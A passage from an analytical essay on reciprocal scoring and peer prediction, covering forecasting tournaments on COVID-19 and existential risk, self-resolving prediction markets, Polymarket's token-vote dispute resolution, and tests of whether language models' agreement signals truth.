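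The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. They told the Brier group that the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would each win $100. They offered the reciprocal group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2 percent across several forecasting tournaments. In the control group, five people chosen by lottery won $100. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for an accuracy prize.

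The researchers standardised the errors so that the control group's mean was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. More negative scores are better.

| Group | Median error, central forecast | Mean error, central forecast | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (433) | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier (423) | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal (428) | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 | 44 |
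| Superforecasters (17) | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the medians of the reciprocal and Brier groups were almost identical (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal group beat the control group (p = 0.001). The mean improvement over the control group was smaller for reciprocal scoring (0.12) than for Brier scoring (0.18). Judging by the published standard deviations, the margin of error on that 0.06 difference is about 0.13 either way. Reciprocal scoring could therefore produce considerably less accurate forecasts than Brier scoring, though the experiment gives no good evidence that it does.

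The other two groups may have outperformed the control group partly because their instructions stressed accuracy. The researchers asked control participants to answer naturally and honestly, as if a friend had asked their opinion. They told the other two groups about superforecasters and offered the best performers a chance to compete as one.

When the researchers counted all five figures, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distances between each figure and the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule for such forecasts. A forecaster gets the best expected score by putting all five figures as close together as possible around her expected value, however unsure she is. The Brier group's typical range from the lowest to the highest figure was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight questions and the same on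 the other two. For new cases in New York, it ran from 122 to about 348, compared with 122 to 413. The researchers had also told the Brier group that a narrower range around the right value scores better, although they warned against overconfidence. The difference in scores may therefore be due more to the measure than to the quality of the forecasts.

A more important limitation is that the scoring was not reciprocal. The participants tried to match the superforecasters, but the superforecasters were trying to win a prize for accuracy and had no reason to predict the participants. The prize made them an anchor, as in the last two columns of the earlier table. The experiment shows that people will make a reasonable effort to predict a panel they believe is accurate, but it doesn't test whether two groups paid only to match each other would stay accurate.

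Participants may have treated predicting the panel's forecast as the same task as predicting the outcome. On new cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, while the reciprocal group's was 122,000, no closer than the control group's 117,000. Most people presumably had no idea how a superforecaster's answer would differ from their own best guess, so they gave their best guess. The method is supposed to produce that response, but it may depend on participants not knowing how the panel tends to forecast.

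### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study did use two teams paid to predict each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments. Over two weeks, the teams forecast American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, both as things stood and under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. For the first four days, forecasters worked without seeing their teammates' views. After that, they could read message boards and see their own team's median. Each forecaster received a fee and a bonus based on the average squared distance between her forecasts and the other team's medians.

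The forecasters expected a combination of a federal mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks for everybody to save the most lives in 2020, with a median estimate of 48,000. They expected the stay-at-home order alone to save 27,500, a ban on gatherings of more than ten people about 22,000, and the mask mandate about 21,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save no lives that year.

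The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A little of this agreement follows from logic, since a combination of policies should save at least as many lives as any of its parts, but that rule determines the order of only seven of the 78 pairs of policies. The rest of the agreement reflects what the teams had read and how they judged it.

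Karger and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the method gives stable results. Stability is useful, but two teams that had read the same epidemiological models and news stories would agree even if those sources were wrong. Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten about a well-known study of COVID-19 policies. When he looked into the question himself, he decided which paper was best and adopted its results. He suspects that forecasters would do the same, in which case their agreement with the paper would not show whether it was right.

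Later research allows a partial check of the forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European areas, which found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. The forecasters had likewise ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. The study also suggested that strict mask rules did more than closing schools and universities, as the forecasters had predicted. However, several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the forecasters' favourite single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their tournament was stricter than most of those imposed by American states. Alexander suggests that those studies measured what such orders add to other restrictions, while the forecasters estimated their total effect. Either explanation could be right, but such differences in definition also make the apparent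 successes less convincing.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were much too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported about 379,000. Karger and colleagues describe the reported total as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, but their appendix gives a median of 333,000 for that percentile and 450,000 for the 95th. The forecasts for 2021 were worse. The median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster put the chance of fewer than 300,000 deaths at 95 percent. By 29 September 2021, the country had already reported almost 317,000 deaths for the year.

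It would be unfair to attribute these errors to the scoring rule, since other projections made in the following weeks gave similar figures for 2020 and the study had no comparison group paid for accuracy. Still, both teams consisted of proven forecasters, and their scores did not reveal the errors. A forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 deaths in 2020 would probably have earned less than a colleague who predicted 280,000.

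After the tournament, the researchers asked the forecasters in an anonymous survey whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the difference at about 15 percent on average. Four respondents said they had thought the other team might be biased, and three said they had thought they might have information the other team lacked. The most common reason, given by seven, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. These seven behaved as the formula predicts, with their team's median as the shared starting point. The 12 who said they had always reported their beliefs may have cared more about being right than about the bonus.

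## Reciprocal scoring on century-long risks: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The two teams in the COVID-19 tournament largely agreed, but informed people disagree far more about whether humanity will survive the century. Karger and colleagues nevertheless proposed in 2022 that tournaments on existential risk should rely heavily on reciprocal scoring.

They would combine reciprocal scoring with questions that resolve within a year or two, which organisers can score by outcome but which may have little to do with extinction. They call reciprocal scores a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of real outcomes. Forecasters would learn their reciprocal scores on a question about 2050 within days, which should keep them careful. In Tetlock's early tournaments, accuracy fell fastest when experts attached to a big theory made five-year forecasts in their own field, and he blamed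 the long wait for feedback.

But within days a forecaster learns only how well she knows her peers' opinions. Karger and colleagues hypothesize that reciprocal forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly than others as the horizon lengthens. They drew their curves from assumed rates of decay because nobody had the data.

### Scoring questions, explanations and policies

They also wanted to reward good questions. A short-range question is useful if its answer would change people's minds about the long-range risk and bring them closer together. For a possible event A, they propose the ratio

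|average forecast if A happens − average forecast if it doesn't| / (ε + average spread of the forecasts in the two cases),

where ε is a small constant. In one of their examples, A is an AI system scoring above 70 percent on a programming test by 2030. Forecasters give annual world economic growth above 15 percent by 2045 a 45 percent chance if A happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If the forecasts in each case have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio is about 3.5. If A is the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, forecasters give the same answer either way and the ratio is zero. The ratio also rises when forecasters share a misconception about what A would mean, because their forecasts are then closer together.

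Explanations would earn credit for making other forecasters more accurate. Suppose a forecaster reads an explanation and raises her forecast from 30 to 50 percent. If the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the explanation earns 0.24. If it doesn't, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the explanation loses 0.16. This part of the plan is scored against what actually happens, so a persuasive but misleading argument loses points once the outcome is known.

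The scheme for policies has no such anchor. As in the COVID-19 tournament, two teams would predict each other's estimates of each policy's effects. Karger and colleagues warn that shared misconceptions are a more serious problem for policies than for explanations.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered or natural diseases, along with dozens of related developments, for dates from 2024 to 2100. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and revised both in teams.

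The Forecasting Research Institute could score the short-range forecasts against events. For the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, and it tried out bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It calls skill at such predictions *intersubjective accuracy*. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) identifies the people whose forecasts were to be predicted only as "other participants", and gives no figures for how well the experts predicted the superforecasters' forecasts or vice versa.

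The institute asked participants for their own estimates of risk separately from their predictions of others' estimates, so it could compare the two. In the 2021 studies, each person gave a single forecast that had to serve as both. Asking separately removes a reason to shade one's own estimate towards the group. However, if only the predictions of others earn money, participants aren't rewarded for thinking hard about their own estimates, which are the ones policymakers want.

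### Four months of argument

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

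The last two rows give the views of experts in the field concerned. The institute says that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Proportionally, they differed almost as much on nuclear extinction (about sevenfold) as on extinction from AI (about eightfold). A reciprocal score based on squared distance would barely penalize the nuclear difference. A participant who predicted 0.074 percent when her peers predicted 0.55 percent would lose about a hundredth of what she would lose for missing by five percentage points on another question. Karger and colleagues had recommended logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

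Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Avital Morris, writing with the institute in 2023, says the researchers had expected the two sides to converge. Participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, such as extinction from AI.

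Some participants blamed the format, complaining of hasty notes, replies that took more than a week, and teammates who hardly took part. One recalled a forecaster who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. About 19 percent of superforecasters and 51 percent of experts dropped out.

A later project gives some reason to doubt that more effort would have helped. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments, yet they converged very little. The researchers also looked for events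 before 2030 that might settle the dispute. Even the best of these would, in expectation, close only about one of the 25 points between the groups.

### Whose opinion counts as the answer

An organiser who uses reciprocal scoring has to choose which group's forecasts to use as the target, and the scores can't be used to tell which group is closer to the truth. The choice hardly matters when the groups agree, but in this tournament they disagreed. A forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 6 percent would get a perfect score against the experts' median but would miss the superforecasters' median by five percentage points.

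Pooling everyone doesn't avoid the choice. If all 89 superforecasters said 1 percent and all 80 experts said 6 percent, the median of the whole group would be 1 percent. With ten more experts, it would be 6 percent. The target would depend on how many people of each kind the organiser recruited and kept, and on where she looked for them. In this tournament, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk.

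The organiser could instead pay each group to match the other, as in the COVID-19 tournament. But this can produce agreement without changing anybody's mind. Suppose the experts believe 6 percent and the superforecasters 1 percent, each group knows what the other believes, and neither finds the other's view a reason to change its own. By the formula in the previous section, they would report:

| Prize for closeness | Experts report | Superforecasters report |
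|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Equal to care for truth | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| Three times care for truth | 3.9% | 3.1% |

With the largest prize, a gap of five points shrinks to less than one, and an organiser who saw only the reports might conclude that the two groups had nearly reached a consensus. In the real tournament, people didn't hide the gap to win a prize.

Karger and colleagues noted in 2022 that a critical condition for reciprocal scoring is that teams can't know each other's starting views. But participants in the tournament had plenty of clues to each other's views on AI. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22 percent, suspected that many others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's published figure of 10 percent as the highest they could respectably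 give.

A shared error can also come from the wording of the question. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An employee of the institute thought that this would affect experts and superforecasters less. But peers who answer in the same format share any effect it has, so a score based on their agreement can't reveal it.

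### The less worried were better at predicting others

The institute found that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, but 0.088 percent among the fifth of them with the best reciprocal scores. Experts with the best scores also gave much lower estimates than other experts, in many cases about a tenth as high.

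The false consensus effect alone could produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the lower estimates are more accurate. Suppose everyone's guess of a group's median falls halfway between the real median and their own view. If the target is the superforecasters' median of 1 percent, a superforecaster who believes 1 percent predicts it exactly, while an expert who believes 6 percent guesses 3.5 percent. If the target is the experts' median of 6 percent, the expert is exactly right and the superforecaster is 2.5 points off, which would make the more worried forecasters the better predictors.

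This explanation fits the experts' result less well if they were predicting only other experts, because the best scores should then have gone to people near the experts' median, not far below it. Either the target included superforecasters, or people who understand others' opinions well are less worried. The second possibility would matter if such people were also better at predicting events. Karger and colleagues cite work by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2022) showing that intersubjective measures help identify talented forecasters. The institute said in 2023 that reciprocal scores appeared to correlate with accuracy over short periods, but that it was unclear whether they did over long ones.

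Other forecasters with good records gave very different answers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that some of the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for recent accuracy were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. They included Samotsvety, a team that had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The reader conceded that the sample was tiny and that social ties might explain the pattern. Extinction and takeover are also different events. Still, an organiser who chose Samotsvety as her target would reward much higher estimates than one who chose the tournament's superforecasters, and she could also cite track records to defend her choice.

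### The first outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

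| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Reciprocal scoring would have worked badly on the Olympiad question. A forecaster who gave the gold medal a 30 percent chance would have been much closer to the truth than either group, with a Brier score of 0.49 against 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. But her forecast would have been 28 points from the superforecasters' figure and 21 from the experts', so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her less than a colleague who repeated either figure. A tournament that relied on such scores until 2025 would have spent three years giving larger rewards to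 less accurate forecasters on this question.

On climate technology, however, the experts did worse than the superforecasters, though both groups were too optimistic. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts.

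The researchers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it had almost no correlation with views on any of the long-term risks. One reason, which Morris had already noted, is that experts and superforecasters often gave similar answers to the short-range questions even when they disagreed sharply about extinction, so the outcomes couldn't favour one side. This is also a problem for reciprocal scoring, because people usually defend a reference panel by citing its record, and neither panel's record is better by this measure.

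In its summary, the institute doesn't report whether the participants who were best at predicting others also did best on these 38 questions. That comparison would test reciprocal scoring more directly than comparing superforecasters with experts. If those participants had also expected the least from AI, they would have earned high reciprocal scores while making some of the tournament's largest errors.

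The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### Later plans

The institute still planned to use reciprocal scoring after 2022. Morris describes plans for a tournament in which two teams with strong records would each predict how the other ranks policies for reducing risk. The project with 22 participants instead looked for events that would change each side's mind, and Morris proposes that in future each side show that it understands the other's arguments before answering them. Such exercises also test people's knowledge of opposing views, but they leave the disagreement visible, and an organiser can run them without first deciding which side's median is the right answer.

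## Markets that settle on their own participants' reports

The organiser of the 2022 tournament had to choose whose median would count as the answer. An organiser could instead score forecasters against people who answer later and know more. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose that forecasters report one at a time, each seeing all the earlier forecasts, and that the last forecast stand in for the outcome. Lehmann calls the word "market" a misnomer, since participants trade only with the organiser's market maker. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe the scheme as sequential peer prediction.

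### How the payments work

After each report, the organiser ends the market with a small fixed probability. She then pays forecasters according to how much closer they brought the forecast to where it ended. For a yes/no question, a forecaster earns

final P(yes) × ln [her P(yes) / previous P(yes)] + final P(no) × ln [her P(no) / previous P(no)],

where "previous" means the forecast just before hers. Somebody who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

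The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too few people report after them to test their forecasts fairly. They don't know they are among the last when they report, so they still have a reason to do the work. If the organiser wants about 20 scored forecasters and five on the flat fee, she ends the market with probability 1/25 after each report. Each forecaster then has an 82 percent chance that her score will count.

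### A chain of three forecasts

In the two-answer example, "yes" starts at 20 percent. Suppose three forecasters in a row have evidence for "yes". If they report honestly and believe one another, the forecast rises to 37, then 58, then 76 percent. If the market ends there and the last two receive the flat fee, the first forecaster earns

0.76 × ln (0.37 / 0.20) + 0.24 × ln (0.63 / 0.80) = 0.41.

She could not have counted on this, because her payment depends on what the other two find:

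| Evidence of the two later forecasters | Final forecast of "yes" | First forecaster earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 76% | +0.41 |
| One of each | 37% | +0.08 |
| Both "no" | 10% | −0.15 |

On average she can expect about 0.08. If she pretended that her evidence pointed to "no", she could expect only about 0.01.

### What the last forecaster must know

If a forecaster is honest and the others believe her, her best guess of the final forecast is her own forecast, because if she expected later evidence to raise it, she would already have reason to forecast higher. But she can also influence the final forecast, and this may tempt her to lie.

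Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example. A question starts at 50 percent. The first forecaster's evidence could move her to either 49 or 99 percent, and it moves her to 49. The only other forecaster has almost no evidence and will more or less repeat whatever she says. She is scored against his forecast with the logarithmic score, and gets −0.69 for honestly saying 49 percent and −0.06 for claiming 99.

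The last forecaster must therefore have plenty of evidence that the scored forecaster lacks. With enough independent evidence, the final forecast will be close to the truth whatever the scored forecaster reports, so predicting it is almost the same task as predicting the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Hiding her report from the last forecaster would not be enough to make her honest, because she would then shade her forecast towards the common prior, as in reciprocal scoring.

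In the two-answer example, one later forecaster is too few to make honesty the better choice. If the first forecaster has evidence for "no", she expects a reward of 0.039 for reporting honestly and 0.041 for claiming the opposite. With two later forecasters, her expected reward for lying falls to 0.015.

Very small probabilities require a much longer chain. If "yes" starts at 0.1 percent and the evidence is as good as before, someone with evidence for "no" gains by claiming to have evidence for "yes" unless at least 12 honest forecasters follow her. Srinivasan and colleagues note that their bounds can change steeply near 0 and 1, but see little practical need for forecasts when the prior is that strong. This is unconvincing for extinction risks, where the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent matters a great deal.

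The proof also assumes a common prior and independent evidence. If the three forecasters in the chain had all read the same article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, which justifies a forecast of 37 percent. But if they treated one another's reports as independent, they would still reach 76 percent, and the first forecaster would still earn 0.41.

### Scoring against the future

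These markets are attractive for long-range questions because new evidence can emerge before they settle. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised a forecast of 30 percent on the Mathematical Olympiad question. But a forecaster who moved a market from the superforecasters' 2.3 percent to 30 percent would have made a profit as long as the final forecast was above about 11.5 percent. An organiser could score forecasts about 2100 in the same way, using forecasts made five or ten years later.

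The organiser would have to choose carefully which later report to score each forecast against. Srinivasan and colleagues consider using the report a fixed number of steps later, which would pay people sooner. But if that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 1 and 99 percent. Each then appears to correct the previous forecaster and agrees perfectly with the report they are scored against, earning about 4.5 each time. With forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, the payments would be infinite. Scoring everybody against one fixed report, such as the last in the market, prevents this and limits what the organiser can lose, but forecasters must then wait until the market ends to be paid. If the organiser has enough forecasters she trusts, she can also put them at the end of the chain as an anchor.

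Without such an anchor, the mechanism can't rule out a chain in which everyone repeats the current price. If a forecaster expects all later reports to return to 20 percent whatever she says, her best report is also 20 percent. She would lose 0.07 by reporting her evidence for "yes". Forecasters in such a chain earn only the flat fees, plus whatever the first one made by setting the price. Honest reporting pays more, but perhaps not enough to cover the cost of research.

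Followers who copy the latest price create the opposite problem. A forecaster who knows they will do this can move the price from 20 to 99 percent without any evidence and earn 1.54, nearly four times what the honest forecaster earned when both her successors agreed with her.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the mechanism on people, and they call for experiments. Lehmann describes a 2019 prediction market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which researchers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75 percent of the results correctly, but its traders had expected it to settle on the replication results, so Lehmann doesn't count it as evidence for self-resolving markets. He compares an ordinary market that everyone knows will settle on its own price to a bubble.

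### Paying voters to agree on what happened

Some systems for settling cryptocurrency bets already reward people for agreeing with their peers and penalize them for disagreeing. A program on a blockchain can hold the stakes and pay the winners, but it needs an *oracle*, a mechanism that supplies facts from outside, to determine who won. In one common design, holders of a digital token vote on what happened. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and those in the minority lose part of their deposited tokens.

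This is output agreement with a penalty. Its designers hope that voters will expect one another to tell the truth, since the truth is the obvious thing to agree on. In January 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in *The P + epsilon Attack* how somebody could corrupt such a vote at no cost. He credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

Suppose the true answer is "no" and voters in the majority earn 10. A briber promises 11 to everyone who votes "yes", payable only if "no" wins.

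| | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| She votes "no" | 10 | 0 |
| She votes "yes", no bribe | 0 | 10 |
| She votes "yes", with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting "yes" pays more whatever the others do. If everyone chooses the higher payment, "yes" wins and the briber owes nothing. The voters have to believe that the briber will pay if the attack fails, but they don't have to believe that it will succeed.

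Buterin's preferred remedy, which he attributes to Paul Sztorc, is to require large deposits and take more of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is. If a voter in a narrow minority loses a deposit of 1,000, the bribe must exceed 1,010. The attack still costs the briber nothing if it works, but he must convince voters that he could pay each of them that much. However, an honest voter also risks losing more if she contradicts a majority she thinks is wrong. Buterin accepts that such votes may work in practice if enough people value honesty for its own sake.

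### A suit and 32 bitcoins

Polymarket, a large prediction market, sends disputed outcomes to a vote of people who hold a token called UMA, according to DL News. Because only disputed outcomes reach a vote, these cases show what the system rewards when the answer is unclear or unpopular, not how often it fails overall.

In 2025 Polymarket asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in what 404 Media describe as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Some traders said this was a suit and others said it wasn't. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes, weighted by the number of tokens each voter had staked:

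| Dispute | Against "yes" | For "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| 30 June | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 July | 94.6% | 5.4% |

On 8 July, the market settled as "no", after trading of $242 million.

The three votes were not independent. In May, according to The Defiant, UMA had already ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. By July, a voter who cared only about her deposit could look up the earlier results and vote the same way without looking at a photograph. The ruling may still have been right, since consistency is a reasonable aim when a word is vague, but the size of the majority is little evidence either way.

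In an article reposted by cryptonewz (2025), a Polymarket trader known as RememberAmalek admits to betting on how UMA will rule instead of on the facts. He wants Polymarket to settle disputes itself.

A 2026 dispute concerned a much clearer fact. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company known for hoarding bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but did not report the sale to the American securities regulator until 1 June. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that someone had proposed "no" as the outcome before the filing became known, and that "no" won again after a challenge. Some token holders argued that the announcement had come too late. In the final review, 98.6 percent of voting power backed "no", according to MEXC's *Polymarket upholds ‘No’ ruling in disputed Strategy Bitcoin sale market* (2026), and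 Polymarket upheld the result.

Two traders who had bet on "yes" sued Polymarket on 3 July for breach of contract and deceptive practices (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026). They say the market's designated source was Strategy's filing (The Defiant, *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*).

Anyone could look up the outcome of this question, unlike that of a forecast for 2100, so the reward itself can be judged. Nobody in the dispute seems to deny that the sale happened before the deadline. If the contract asked only about the date of the sale, as the traders maintain, the scheme rewarded the holders of nearly all the voting power for a wrong answer and penalised the few who were right. If the contract also required an announcement by the deadline, the majority was right, but the voters would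 have earned the same under either reading.

Concentrated voting power makes these markets easier to manipulate. In June 2026 a $345 million market on a peace deal between the United States and Iran was in dispute because the two countries had announced only an interim agreement, while the contract required a permanent end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reports that nine anonymous holders controlled half the voting power. A briber would have little difficulty finding whom to pay among so few. A large holder who had also bet on the market might vote for the outcome that paid them, even without a bribe.

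Polymarket still reviews contested outcomes. In December 2026, its market on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, went into final review after traders challenged two proposed "yes" outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

### The crowd as a provisional answer

A milder practice is to use other people's forecasts only until the outcome is known. The benchmark ForecastBench does this for questions from forecasting platforms under its 2024 rules.

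Scoring forecasts against the crowd's forecast can favour different forecasters than scoring them against the outcome. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30 percent chance, a model forecasts 50 percent, and the true chance is 50 percent. Scored against the crowd, this model has a squared error of 0.04, while a model that copies the crowd has an error of zero. Their expected Brier scores against the outcome are 0.25 and 0.29 respectively, so the copier does worse on average.

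The crowd is also a better target than a group of token holders, because platforms score or pay its members according to what eventually happens. A crowd forecast made some time after the model's may also contain new evidence, like the last report in a self-resolving market. But if a question stays open for decades, a model with better information than the crowd would get no credit for it until the question resolves.

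## Language models as each other's peers: tests of correlated error

Language models are the easiest peers to recruit, since an organiser can collect a hundred answers from them in minutes. But their agreement is useful only if they don't all make the same mistakes. A method that favours answers more common than the models predicted works only if some of them have the right answer and expect the rest to miss it. Researchers have tested both conditions on questions with known answers.

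### Surprisingly likely answers

An early result was encouraging. Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea behind the Bayesian truth serum for use inside a single model. Goel scored each possible answer by the ratio

P(answer after the question) / P(answer after a bare question mark).

A model asked which city houses the Dutch government may favour Amsterdam partly because Amsterdam appears so often in all kinds of text. Dividing by the second probability removes that advantage and helps the correct answer, The Hague. The "peers" here are the many passages the model learned from.

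Goel tried this on seven versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Picking the answer with the highest ratio, instead of the most probable one, raised accuracy from 36 to 52 percent for the largest GPT-2 and from 34 to 58 percent for the smallest LLaMA-2.

Some of the gain comes from correcting for answer length. Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more words, and the ratio cancels much of this effect. When Goel corrected only for length, the same LLaMA-2 model reached 54 percent, which leaves four points of the gain attributable to surprise. The length correction did not help the largest GPT-2, so surprise probably contributed to that model's gain.

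TruthfulQA also suits the method, because its creators looked for questions on which the common answer is wrong. On tautologies, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, the small LLaMA-2's accuracy fell from 86 to 29 percent. Still, the ratio usually helped or made little difference on two ordinary reasoning benchmarks, so it did more than contradict the obvious answer.

### Polling five models

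In *Consensus is Not Verification* (titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* in the conference version), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test with separate models as the crowd. Five open models, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, each answered every question 25 times with "yes" or "no", or "true" or "false", giving 125 votes per question. In separate prompts, the models also stated their confidence and predicted what percentage of language models would say "yes".

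The researchers compared five ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that is more common than predicted. None consistently beat asking one model once, whether the researchers polled each model separately or pooled all 125 votes. The table shows the range across models for the separate polls.

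| Questions | Single answer right | Majority of 25 right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, facts (100) | 61–80% | 61–80% | 60–82% |
| Com2Sense, common sense (100) | 52–76% | 28–77% | 33–75% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert level (35) | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% |
| Events after the models' training (100) | 49–53% | 45–54% | 48–52% |

On the common-sense questions, voting lowered accuracy by more than 20 points for three of the four models tested, which is odd. A drop that large can happen only if many wrong majorities are narrow. Narrow majorities should flip easily when the sampling changes, but on these questions they hardly ever did. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers collected or parsed the answers.

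On the expert questions, the opposite of the pooled surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time. As a training reward, the rule would have favoured the wrong answer on about 28 of the 35 questions. (An appendix to the paper credits the rule with large gains on this set, which contradicts both the main text and the results for individual models.)

I would not conclude from this that surprise generally points away from the truth. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer. When there are only two possible answers, that selection leaves questions that models tend to get wrong. Reversing an ordinary majority vote would also have worked, with 71 to 91 percent accuracy depending on the model. The result does show that the surprisingly popular rule failed in the situation Prelec, Seung and McCoy designed it for, where most respondents are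 wrong.

The results on forecasting questions seem to me the least informative that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report, though they regard these questions as their clearest negative test. Every rule did about as well as tossing a coin, but the prompts contained no news and no model beat a coin toss on its own, so there was probably no evidence for any rule to use.

The models' predictions of one another's vote shares closely matched the real shares, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. This is the study's most worrying finding for peer prediction, because a reward for predicting peers would strengthen something these models already do well, with no assurance that their answers would become more accurate.

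### The same wrong answers

The large number of votes helped little, partly because 25 answers from one model are close to a single answer repeated. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9 percent of cases.

Different models also repeat one another's errors. Mathematics problems test this better than yes/no questions do, because they allow many wrong answers, whereas two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must give the same answer. On the MATH benchmark, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed a problem, they converged on the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time.

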